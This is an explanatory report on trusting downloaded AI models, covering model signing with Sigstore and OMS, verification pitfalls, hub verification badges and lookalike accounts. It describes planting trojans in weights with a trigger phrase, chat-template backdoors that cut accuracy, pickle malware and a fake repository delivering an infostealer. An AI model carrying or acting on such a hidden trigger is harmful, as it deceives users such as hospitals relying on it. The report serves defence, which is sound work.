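# What model signing and AI bills of materials show about whether a model can be trusted

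## What does a person trust when they download a model?

Many AI models are distributed as files. A company, university or hobbyist trains a model and uploads the files to a model hub, a site where people publish models and download them to run on their own machines. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. Most of the popular language models on such sites are open-weight. Their publishers release the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, but typically not the details of the training. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* defines open-source software as also including the training code, data and architecture. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore has all its weights but knows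 very little about where they came from.

Four measures are meant to supply some of that missing knowledge. A publisher can sign the model's files cryptographically, sign a record of how it made them, and publish an AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the base models, datasets, software and licences that went into the system. The hub can verify that an account belongs to the organisation it names. How useful these measures are depends on what can go wrong between the training data and the user, so it helps to start with what is in the download.

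### The parts of a release

The weights are by far the largest part of a release, but a model cannot run on them alone. A configuration file, usually config.json, specifies the network's structure. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this file as mandatory. The tokenizer splits text into short pieces (tokens) and gives each one a number, because the network computes with numbers. The chat template is a small program that formats a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. It runs every time somebody sends the model a message.

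Some releases also include Python code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that older networks consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could fully describe, but many newer ones have custom parts that users would have to rebuild by hand without the code. Their study covered about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. Publishers may also release adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model.

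Each of these parts can change what the user gets. A malicious adapter can alter a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and a doctored tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split up, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out. Users also can't always inspect the parts as separate files. GGUF, a popular format for running models on modest hardware, stores the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in a single binary file.

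### From the training data to a hospital

This report uses one invented but realistic example throughout. A hospital wants a language model to summarise nurses' notes from its emergency department and mark the patients a doctor should see first. Patient records must stay in the building, so the hospital will run the model on its own computer, which has one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It chooses an open-weight model with eight billion parameters (weights) from a well-known publisher and downloads a 4-bit copy that a volunteer made and uploaded. Some Japanese hospitals already run language models on internal servers to help with documentation, according to *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* tested models of this size for clinical notes because they fit on a 16-gigabyte card at 4 bits.

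The model on the hospital's computer began with text, much of it from the web and written by people the publisher has never met. The publisher trains a general-purpose model on that text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Google (2025) describes three stages behind a typical application (training the foundation model, fine-tuning it, and building it into a product) and notes that different teams or even companies usually handle them, with a hub in between. At each handover, someone could tamper with what is passed on.

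A volunteer then makes a smaller copy of the model, because eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, which fills the hospital's card and leaves no room to work. This is done by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. The program divides the weights into blocks and keeps a 4-bit code for each weight plus a scale for each block. In a simple case with a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as the code 7 and read back as 0.14. The file shrinks to between four and five gigabytes. Publishers of large models generally release the full-precision weights and leave the small copies to others. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, and estimated that GGUF made up roughly 89.5% of the quantized distributions there.

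Quantization changes a model even when no one intends harm. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 68.90% on an emergency triage test at 16 bits and 43.06% at 4 bits. That is one model on one test, and others may lose far less, but a hospital that downloads a quantized copy can't assume that the publisher's scores for the original apply to it.

Ordinary software reaches its users by a similar route. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well people record and protect a piece of software's origin and build. Its *Supply chain threats* lists nine points between producer and user where an attack can enter, and most have a counterpart for models. The publisher could be malicious, an intruder could alter the training run, someone with a stolen password could replace the upload, or the hospital could pick an account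 whose name differs by one letter from the one it wanted.

### Trojans and malicious code

A trojan, often called a backdoor in research papers, is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to 2013, when Geigel embedded a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific sequence.

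*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of how little it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. Someone fine-tunes a small model to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even when the user says they think it is Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. The trained model still answers ordinary questions as well as before, with about 88% correct, but when the phrase comes first, it agrees with the user that the capital is Quito. A working trojan does this on nearly every triggered question, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to guess it. No readable line in the model file states the rule, which exists only as small changes to a great many numbers.

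In the hospital's case, the trigger could be a phrase in a nurse's note, and the hidden behaviour could be marking the patient as low urgency. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar attack on clinical models that predict which patients will die in hospital, where a planted error could delay treatment.

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware, carried in a script, a configuration or a file format, that runs when somebody loads the model. The standard example is Python's pickle format, PyTorch's default for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild a saved object, and those instructions can call functions that have nothing to do with the object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that, when opened, returns a harmless sentence and runs an inserted command. The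 custom Python code described above is a more direct route, because setting trust_remote_code=True lets the repository's scripts run with the same privileges as any other program on the machine.

This kind of malware does its damage when the model is loaded, regardless of what anyone types afterwards, and it consists of instructions that a scanner can look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore recommends conventional malware scanning for the code and treats poisoned weights as a separate research problem, because a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions. A format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, avoids the pickle problem but does not protect against trojans, because they are stored as numbers in the weights. Hugging Face warns that its scanner is not foolproof, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025),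 in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code through sharing tools whose makers promote them as secure.

The word "backdoor" can mislead people who rely on security scans. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. "Backdoor" is one of the database's three threat categories, and it means a hidden change to the network's architecture, the structure of its computation. A trojan in the learned weights alone involves no such change, so a hospital that sees a clean scan on a download page learns something about malware but almost nothing about trojans.

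A chat template can carry a backdoor even when the weights are the publisher's own. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates inside GGUF files, so that the template inserted hidden instructions into the prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Across eighteen models, accuracy on triggered factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and the files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. To a user this looks just like a trojan in the weights, but a person can find the extra lines by extracting the template and reading it, though it may run to hundreds of lines.

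### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestations

Much of the defence against tampering starts with the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common method SHA-256 gives 64 hexadecimal digits for any input, whether one word or a 16-gigabyte weight file. Changing a single byte produces a very different hash. The hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but if the first letter is capitalized, it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so a matching hash is very good evidence that two files are identical. However, hashes don't measure how different two files are. The volunteer's quantization rewrites nearly the whole file and a saboteur might change one byte, but in both cases the hospital learns only that the hashes do not match.

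A hash on a web page gives no protection if an attacker can edit the page. A digital signature addresses this problem with a pair of linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a signing system for software, hashes the content and then signs the hash. The verifier, whoever checks the files before using them, hashes the downloaded copy and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if a single byte has changed or if the signature was made with a different private key. Because a model has many files, its publisher can sign a manifest that lists each file with its hash.

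Anyone can generate a key pair, and a public key doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that verifiers already trust, that a public key belongs to a particular identity, such as an e-mail address or a company. The hospital then relies on that organisation to have checked the identity and on the publisher to have kept its private key safe.

An attestation is a signed claim about a file that includes the file's hash, so that nobody can attach the claim to a different file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts these claims into three categories. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim gives some other fact about it, such as its score on a benchmark. Each claim is qualified with "as attested by identity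 A". The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but the claim may still be false, as CoSAI acknowledges. Under its scheme, the user first decides whether to trust the identity, then checks the signature, then believes the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts that identity less in future.

Someone also has to run the check. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of their flagged models (22.1%) in the code of at least one open-source project. They saw no evidence of provenance verification in the recurring code patterns around those models.

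### Four questions inside "trustworthy"

When the hospital's managers ask whether the model is trustworthy, they are asking several things at once:

- Who released these files?
- Has anyone altered them since?
- How did their makers produce them?
- How does the model behave on every input it could receive?

Google made a similar list when it proposed applying software signing and SLSA to models. It asked who published the model, what code and datasets went into it, and whether someone could have swapped it for a tampered version. The list leaves out behaviour. Google explains that inspecting a model is not enough to determine whether someone injected bad behaviour, so users need to know how it was made.

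A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. Suppose the volunteer signs the 4-bit file. The hospital can now confirm that the file came from the holder of the volunteer's key and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still contain a trojan that the volunteer put there. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a cheating quantizer can sign a poisoned copy as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. The publisher's signature doesn't help, because it covers the 16-bit files and the 4-bit file has a different hash.

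A record of how a model was made gives a person more to go on, but it can also mislead. A truthful record might list a large web crawl as training data without anyone, even the publisher, knowing that the crawl contained poisoned pages. Anthropic and its partners planted a simple trojan with 250 documents. If the publisher is the attacker, the record is the attacker's own account. SLSA acknowledges that it has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software, and an open-weight model whose training data and code are private is in much the same position.

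The question about behaviour differs from the others because it covers every possible input, and no one can test a model on all of them. A signature check takes one file and returns one answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than thirty years. Real triggers are somewhat easier to hit, since Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions often work too. CoSAI, which wants model signing everywhere, states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to test as well.

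The hospital could also test the 4-bit copy by running it on a thousand old triage notes and comparing the results with its doctors' decisions. That would very likely expose a loss as large as Qwen3-8B's, but it would miss a trojan whose trigger appears in none of the notes.

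## What does a valid signature on a model prove?

A signature can help answer two of the hospital's questions: who released the files, and whether anyone has altered them since. In June 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published the main format designed for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format works for models of any size and file type. The reference program for OMS is model-signing, a free Python tool from the Sigstore project.

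### From a folder of files to a signature

Suppose the publisher of the hospital's model has a folder with the 16-bit weights, split across four files, and the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. The publisher runs model-signing on the folder. The program reads every file and computes its hash, using SHA-256 unless the signer picks another method. It collects the results in a manifest, part of which might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight digits:

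| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 7d1f03ae… |
| tokenizer.json | c2905b6e… |
| model-00001-of-00004.safetensors | 41e8d7f2… |

Hashing is the slowest step, because the program has to read the whole model. At 500 megabytes a second, a 16-gigabyte model would take about half a minute. For very large models, the program can hash one-gigabyte pieces in parallel, as Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* explains, but this makes the manifest longer.

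The program then puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The format has room for other information, and Maruseac and colleagues want to include details such as the training data sources and the model's version. Next, the program signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope, using the Dead Simple Signing Envelope format. Finally, it adds whatever a verifier will need for the check, such as a certificate, and writes everything to one small file in the Sigstore bundle format, named model.sig by default. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that the program uses the bundle format even for signers who use no other part of Sigstore.

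The signature is stored in a separate file alongside the model, so signing doesn't change the weights. CoSAI prefers this because putting signatures inside models would mean adapting a growing number of model formats.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, as Linux distributors do with software packages. Red Hat objects that people could then mix signed files from different releases, such as this year's weights with last year's tokenizer. Every signature would still be valid, even though the publisher never released that combination. A single signature over the manifest prevents this. Because the manifest lists a hash for each file, a verifier could still check only the files it intends to load, which CoSAI considers useful when a hub offers the same model in several formats.

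### Checking the files against the manifest

To verify a model, the program checks the signature on the statement, extracts the manifest, hashes the files on the verifier's disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. Red Hat engineers signed and verified the folder of a small model from IBM's Granite family. When they deleted config.json and verified the folder again, the check failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

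An added file normally makes the check fail too, because the manifest doesn't list it. Without this protection, the software that loads a model may pick up a script or chat template that the publisher never shipped. Verifiers can turn the protection off with an option to ignore unsigned files, which was added in version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. NVIDIA, the chip maker, uses the same format to sign the skills it publishes for AI agents, and it advises strict checking before a production release unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

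The signer can also leave files out of the manifest. By default the program skips only files that belong to the version-control system git, but a signer can exclude any path, and Sigstore's example excludes the README. Sigstore intends the option for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the signer won't distribute, but the program can't enforce this. If a publisher excluded the chat template, someone with access to the hub could rewrite it, and the signature would stay valid. Since version 1.1.0 the signature file has listed the excluded files, and the verifying program can skip them automatically, so a careful verifier should read that list before relying on the result.

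The project's developers have not settled what to exclude. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed skipping signature and attestation files by default, so that people could later attach more signed claims to a model without invalidating the original signature. But someone could then also delete or replace one of those claims, and the model signature would still verify. In April 2026 the developers put the proposal on hold until they had a general rule for exclusions.

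The verifying program can also be wrong. When a check failed, version 1.0 of the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed, and it reported success to any script that had called it. Version 1.0.1 fixed this bug. A hospital whose script loaded models only after a successful check would have loaded a tampered model under version 1.0.

### Keys and certificates

The simplest way to sign a model is with a bare key pair. The hospital then has to get the publisher's public key from a source it trusts. The bundle also carries key material, but checking a signature against a key from the same download would be pointless, since an attacker who replaced the model would have included their own key.

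With certificates, the hospital needs to obtain only one trusted certificate. A certificate authority signs the publisher's certificate, sometimes through one or more intermediate certificates, and the hospital checks the chain back to the trusted one. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users check the model folder against a public certificate they download from NVIDIA's catalogue. Publishers may also sign their own certificates, though Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. To guard against theft, a publisher can keep the private key on a hardware device, which Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* also supports.

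All of these methods require the publisher to keep a private key secret for years. Anyone who copies the key can sign models in the publisher's name on their own computer, and the publisher may never find out.

### Signing with a login

Sigstore's default method avoids the long-lived secret. Its developers call it "keyless" signing, although it does use a key for a short time. It works like this:

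1. The signer logs in through a browser with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues a token, a short-lived message confirming, for example, that this person controls the address release@publisher.example. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes this login.
2. The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
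3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to the address and the login provider. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the statement and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. The program saves the certificate and a receipt from the log in model.sig. Nobody needs the private key any more, so the program discards it.

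An automated pipeline can sign models the same way. Its identity might be a specific workflow file on one branch of a GitHub repository, which is more precise than an e-mail address. To misuse that identity, an intruder would have to make the workflow run on the wrong files, not just guess an employee's password.

Rekor is append-only, meaning that its operators can add entries but not change or remove them. The receipt contains a proof that the entry is in the log. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the proof for C consists of the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier combines C's hash with D's, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks the answer against the root, which the log's operators have signed. Each doubling of the log adds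 one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about thirty hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

The receipt also gives the time of the entry, so the program can confirm that the log received the signature while the certificate was valid. The hospital can therefore check a signature long after the certificate has expired.

The log lets publishers notice misuse of their identity only if they check it. It records a signing that has already happened, and usually only the publisher can tell that an entry is unauthorised. If nobody is watching, a rogue insider's model passes verification like any other. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it says that monitoring the log means a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to monitor the log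 for their own identity, and Sigstore was still developing a tool to do this automatically when it released that version.

### The hospital's check

The publisher's signature can't match the volunteer's 4-bit file, so suppose the hospital's IT staff download the publisher's 16-bit release instead and plan to quantize it themselves. The model is in a folder called triage-8b, with the signature file beside it. They run this command, where PROVIDER stands for the web address of the publisher's login service:

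```
model_signing verify triage-8b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@publisher.example \
  --identity_provider PROVIDER
```

The program confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names this address and provider, and that the log contains the signature. It then checks the signature itself and hashes the files. If everything matches, it prints "Verification succeeded".

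The hospital's staff have to enter the signer's expected identity themselves. Signing works with the default settings, but according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, verification has "no sensible defaults". This is a sound design because an attacker who took over the publisher's account on the hub could upload a poisoned model, create a free Google account and sign the files with it. The signature would be valid, the log would have an entry and every hash would match. The only sign of trouble would be the address in the certificate, and the hospital would spot it only if it knew which address to expect.

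If staff copy the signer's e-mail address from the signature file or the page where they found the model, the check doesn't show that the signer is the publisher. They need to get the address through a separate channel, such as the publisher's own website or a contract. IBM's documentation for its Granite models tells users to enter an exact address and IBM's own login service, though IBM still calls model signing an experimental feature. The check includes the login service because that service confirms who holds the address, and another service might do so less carefully.

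CoSAI recommends verifying the signature right after the download and, ideally, again just before the program loads the model into memory, because someone could change the files on the hospital's disk in between. A hub could run the check and show the result on the model's page, but the hospital would then have to trust the hub to do it properly.

### What "Verification succeeded" means

When the hospital's command succeeds with the strict settings, the staff can conclude that someone able to log in as release@publisher.example with that provider signed a list of hashes at about the time in the log. They also know that the files in the folder match the list, with nothing missing or added, apart from any files the signer or the hospital chose to ignore.

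Even this conclusion assumes that the login provider checked the signer properly, Fulcio and Rekor operated honestly, and the hospital has a genuine copy of the verifying program. These assumptions are reasonable, and much ordinary software depends on similar ones.

If the list was signed with a bare key, the hospital learns only that the signer held the private key. It has no login to trace and no independent record of when the list was signed.

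A valid signature doesn't show that the files were sound when the publisher signed them. Google presents signing as a way to confirm that an application uses exactly the model its developers created, but it can confirm this only if nobody tampered with the model before it was signed. NVIDIA says it signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible and adding another attestation at publication.

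CoSAI mentions the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, as a case in which leaked keys let attackers sign malicious software, but it is better known as an example of tampering before signing. The intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the software with its own key. Customers who checked the signature could correctly confirm that SolarWinds had signed the update, even though the update was malicious. A trojan planted during a model's training would pass a signature check in the same way.

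### Stolen logins, missing signatures and old versions

If an attacker steals a publisher's private key, the attacker's signatures look exactly like the publisher's. Signatures the publisher made before the theft also become doubtful, because a bare-key signature has no trustworthy date. The publisher has to generate a new key, sign its good models again and find a way to notify everyone who has the old public key.

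A stolen login is just as dangerous at first. The attacker can obtain a certificate in the publisher's name, and the hospital's command will succeed. Afterwards, though, the publisher is in a better position because the public log records every signing and its time. The publisher can find the entries for its address that it did not make. Signatures from before the theft are still good, because the log shows when they were made. The publisher must still recover its account, but it has no long-lived key to replace.

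An attacker may not need to forge a signature, because they can replace the model's files and delete model.sig. The hospital then has no signature to check, and many people would load the model anyway, since unsigned models are common. A missing signature is a warning only to users who know that the publisher signs all its models. CoSAI argues that nobody could pass off a model as the work of a publisher that signs everything it makes, but this holds only if users refuse an unsigned one. The hospital could write that refusal into the script that loads its models.

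An attacker can also serve an old version. Suppose the publisher finds that its March release gives bad advice on drug interactions and replaces it in June. An attacker who controls a mirror site, or the connection to one, can keep offering the March files with their genuine March signature. The command succeeds because the publisher did sign those files. The hospital gives the command an identity and a provider to check, but no version or date, and the signature doesn't show that a newer release exists.

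Some software update systems deal with this problem by having the publisher regularly sign a short-lived list of current versions. The update program refuses expired lists, so an attacker can't serve an old one for long. OMS, as Maruseac and colleagues describe it, has no such list, so the hospital has to find out the current version directly from the publisher. It can use model-signing to compute a single hash of the whole release and compare it with one that the publisher posts on its own site. It could also check the signing time in the log, which would show that the "new" model dates from March.

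### Withdrawing a signed release

A publisher can delete a faulty model from its page, but that does not cancel the signature. Copies on other sites and on users' disks still pass verification. The publisher can't remove the signature's entry from Rekor, because the log is append-only. Revoking the certificate would achieve little, because a keyless certificate expires soon after signing.

Revocation makes more sense for a long-lived certificate, which the issuing authority can declare invalid. But revoking the certificate affects every model signed with it, good or bad. The hospital's software also has to consult the list of revoked certificates, but the certificate check that Maruseac and colleagues demonstrate takes only the model, the signature and a trusted certificate as inputs.

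The hospital could instead follow CoSAI's advice and stop trusting the signer by removing release@publisher.example from the identities it accepts. It would then also reject all of that publisher's sound models. Publishers can reduce this problem by using separate identities for separate products, so that users can stop trusting one without rejecting the others. For example, the address IBM gives for verifying its Granite models is specific to that product line.

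The most precise method is to block the release by its hash. The publisher announces that the March release is faulty and gives its hash, and the hospital adds the hash to a list that its loading script refuses. CoSAI calls rules of this kind a deployment policy and suggests that they can include conditions that no signature covers, such as a ban on pickle files. The publisher could also sign the withdrawal notice to show that it is genuine. But an attacker who is serving the March files is unlikely to pass the notice along, so in practice withdrawal depends on someone at the hospital checking the publisher's announcements.

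### From a proposal to signed claims

Google proposed applying software signing and SLSA to models in 2023, and the project's code repository, Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), dates from August of that year. NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, later joined the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version on 4 April 2025 and recommended checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, when a team deploys it and when someone builds another model on it. Some organisations were already using signatures in the earlier experimental format, and version 1.0.1 had to reproduce that format's bugs to verify those signatures.

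The OMS specification followed in June 2025. It describes the format separately from the Python program, so others can write their own tools for it. Version 1.1.0 of the program added hardware keys and support for organisations that run private copies of Sigstore. Version 1.1.1, from 10 October 2025, fixed a bug that broke signing with the default settings in the Python library. It was still the version in the project's documentation in June 2026. Sigstore calls the programming interface stable, but the package's listing still labels the package alpha software.

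CoSAI's paper sets out three levels of maturity for signing. At the basic level, a signature ties a model's files to an identity, which is what the hospital's command checks and what the current program offers. Beyond that, CoSAI wants people to sign each model they have fine-tuned, distilled or quantized, and to link the signature to the model they started from. The volunteer who made the 4-bit copy could then name the publisher's signed release as its source. The hospital would know whom to hold responsible, but it still couldn't use the publisher's hashes to confirm that the 4-bit weights came from that release.

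The most advanced level adds signed claims about how a model was made and how it performed on tests, along with rules for acting on those claims automatically. A hospital might accept only models with a signed score above some threshold on a triage test, or reject any model whose signed record includes training data the hospital does not trust. CoSAI hopes that a future release of the signing program will support provenance claims. It also expects organisations at different levels to exchange models for some time, which will leave gaps in the chain of provenance. A company may keep detailed signed records of its own fine-tuning but have only a plain signature for the base model.

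## What does a verified publisher account prove?

Few people at the hospital would routinely check the model's signature, but everyone who opens its page sees the publisher's name. Some publishers also have a badge, which means that the hub has marked the account as belonging to the organisation it names. The badge's main advantage over a signature is that users can read it without any software or effort. What they can conclude from it depends on what the hub checked before granting it.

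### What hubs check

GitHub, where programmers share code, puts a "Verified" badge on an organisation's profile after the organisation proves that it owns a web domain, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. Sites usually test ownership by asking the organisation to put a code in the domain's public DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can edit. GitHub also requires the website and e-mail address on the profile to match the verified domain. If the two use different domains, the organisation must verify both.

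If the hospital's publisher had a GitHub badge, the hospital would know that whoever runs the account also controls the domain on its profile. The hospital would still need to know that the domain belongs to the publisher, because someone who bought publisher-models.example could prove ownership of it and get the same badge as the owner of publisher.example.

GitHub's badge applies to the profile and doesn't certify any particular file. GitHub also labels some individual commits (saved changes to a repository) "Verified", but that label comes from a separate system in which the person making the change signs it with a key.

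Hugging Face also marks some organisations as verified. According to the December 2024 version of its guide *Managing organizations*, a user creates an organisation by filling in a form. The organisation can then enter a domain name in its settings, which lets anyone whose Hugging Face account has a matching e-mail address join. The guide does not mention any proof that the organisation owns the domain, and it gives no conditions for a badge. A hospital that wanted to rely on a badge would have to ask Hugging Face what it had checked.

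An organisation's name on an account is weak evidence that the organisation runs it. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified Hugging Face organisation under the name of a real company. Employees of that company found the account, took it for the official one and joined. If an employee uploads a private model to an account like this, the person who registered it can take the model. Having real employees as members also makes the account look more genuine to others.

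A check mark beside a model may have nothing to do with the publisher's identity. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for building and running models, lists many models from Hugging Face in its catalogue. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explain that a green check mark beside one of these models means Google has verified that it can run on Vertex AI. They found check marks on models whose publishers no longer had a Hugging Face account. A hospital employee could easily mistake the mark for an endorsement of the publisher.

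### Trusting the hub or the publisher

Suppose the hospital downloads the publisher's 16-bit release from a page with a badge. To conclude that the files are the publisher's, it has to assume that the hub identified the organisation properly, that only the publisher's staff could upload to the account, and that nobody has since changed the files on the hub's servers. The hospital can't test any of these assumptions itself.

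If the hospital instead checks the publisher's signature against an identity it got from a source other than the hub, it can detect altered files even if the hub is dishonest or compromised. The check works the same way for files from a mirror site or a USB stick. The hospital still relies on other parties, such as the service that confirmed the signer's login, but an attacker who controls the hub doesn't automatically control them. The hub could still withhold the files or deliver an old release.

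A signature covers one list of files and their hashes, while a badge covers an account and appears above everything in it, including files uploaded later. If someone steals an employee's laptop with a saved Hugging Face login, they can upload a poisoned model to the publisher's account, and the badge will appear above that too. To sign the model in the publisher's name, the thief would also need the signing key or signing login. Some publishers may keep these on the same laptop or in the same automated pipeline as the Hugging Face login, in which case a single theft would let the attacker both upload and sign the model.

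Software that downloads models usually doesn't check the publisher's verification badge. A script requests a model by its account and name, such as publisher/triage-8b, and the hub sends the files. A person may have looked at the badge when writing the script, perhaps a year ago, but a script can verify a signature every time it runs.

### Lookalike accounts

Criminals have long uploaded malicious software under names that resemble those of well-known projects. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes the same tactic on Hugging Face, using organisation names similar or identical to those of known companies. An identical name is available if the real company hasn't registered it.

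In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration with a language model. *PoisonGPT* describes how they edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it spread misinformation on one specific task and performed as before on others. Standard benchmarks therefore didn't reveal the change. The two then uploaded the model to Hugging Face. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the account was named EleuterAI, one letter short of the real name, and the model credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing. The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the tampering.

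The false answer came from the model's weights, as it would with a trojan, but it needed no secret trigger, only a question on the right subject. A user who downloaded only from accounts with a verified badge would have avoided the misspelled EleuterAI account, provided that the real EleutherAI had a badge. The badge would not have helped if someone with access to the real account had uploaded the same edited weights.

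In May 2026, attackers spread malware through a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model released in late April that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine repository was openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). The copy was Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and someone in a hurry could mistake Open-OSS for an OpenAI account.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. But they changed the instructions to tell users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or a Python script, loader.py, on other systems.

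The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it was verifying a checksum (a file's hash). That function fetched a command from a public website and ran it out of sight. On Windows, this eventually ran a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it.

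The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-made, such as a first name and a surname followed by three digits. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also concludes that the attackers probably generated some of the downloads themselves. Nobody has published a count of real victims. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

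Popularity was therefore worthless as a sign of quality here, and a badge would have been much better. The attackers could create hundreds of accounts to like their page, but under a rule like GitHub's they could not have proved that they owned OpenAI's domain. A user who accepted Privacy Filter only from OpenAI's verified account would have avoided the malware. But the user had to know that the model came from OpenAI and notice that this page belonged to someone else. Many honest people on Hugging Face have no badge, so a missing badge alone doesn't look alarming.

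Signatures might have helped in a different way if OpenAI had signed its release and the attackers had copied the signature along with the files. A strict check would then have failed, because loader.py and start.bat would not have been on the signed list of files. But the attackers could have left the signature out. Users would also have had to run the check before following the instructions on the page, because the damage began with the first script.

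The attackers used malicious code and did not need a trojan in any weights. A programmer who read loader.py could have found the suspicious function. The script fetched its command from an outside website, so the malware was not in the repository and the attackers could replace it without changing any file on Hugging Face. Legitimate software has a similar weakness, because a publisher's signature on a script doesn't cover anything the script downloads later.

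Requiring a verified badge would have helped less against the attackers' other repositories. HiddenLayer found six more, with nearly the same loader, that an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. One was named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other five had "GGUF" in their names, like the small copies that volunteers make. People who want a small copy expect to get it from a stranger, so the attackers did not have to impersonate a company. The hospital's 4-bit model also comes from a volunteer. If the hospital accepted only verified publishers, it would have to give up that copy and probably make its own.

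### Account names that change hands

A correct name can also lead to the wrong publisher. Saraf and Balassiano found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a model under the same name as the old one, and any program that requests that name will receive the new owner's files.

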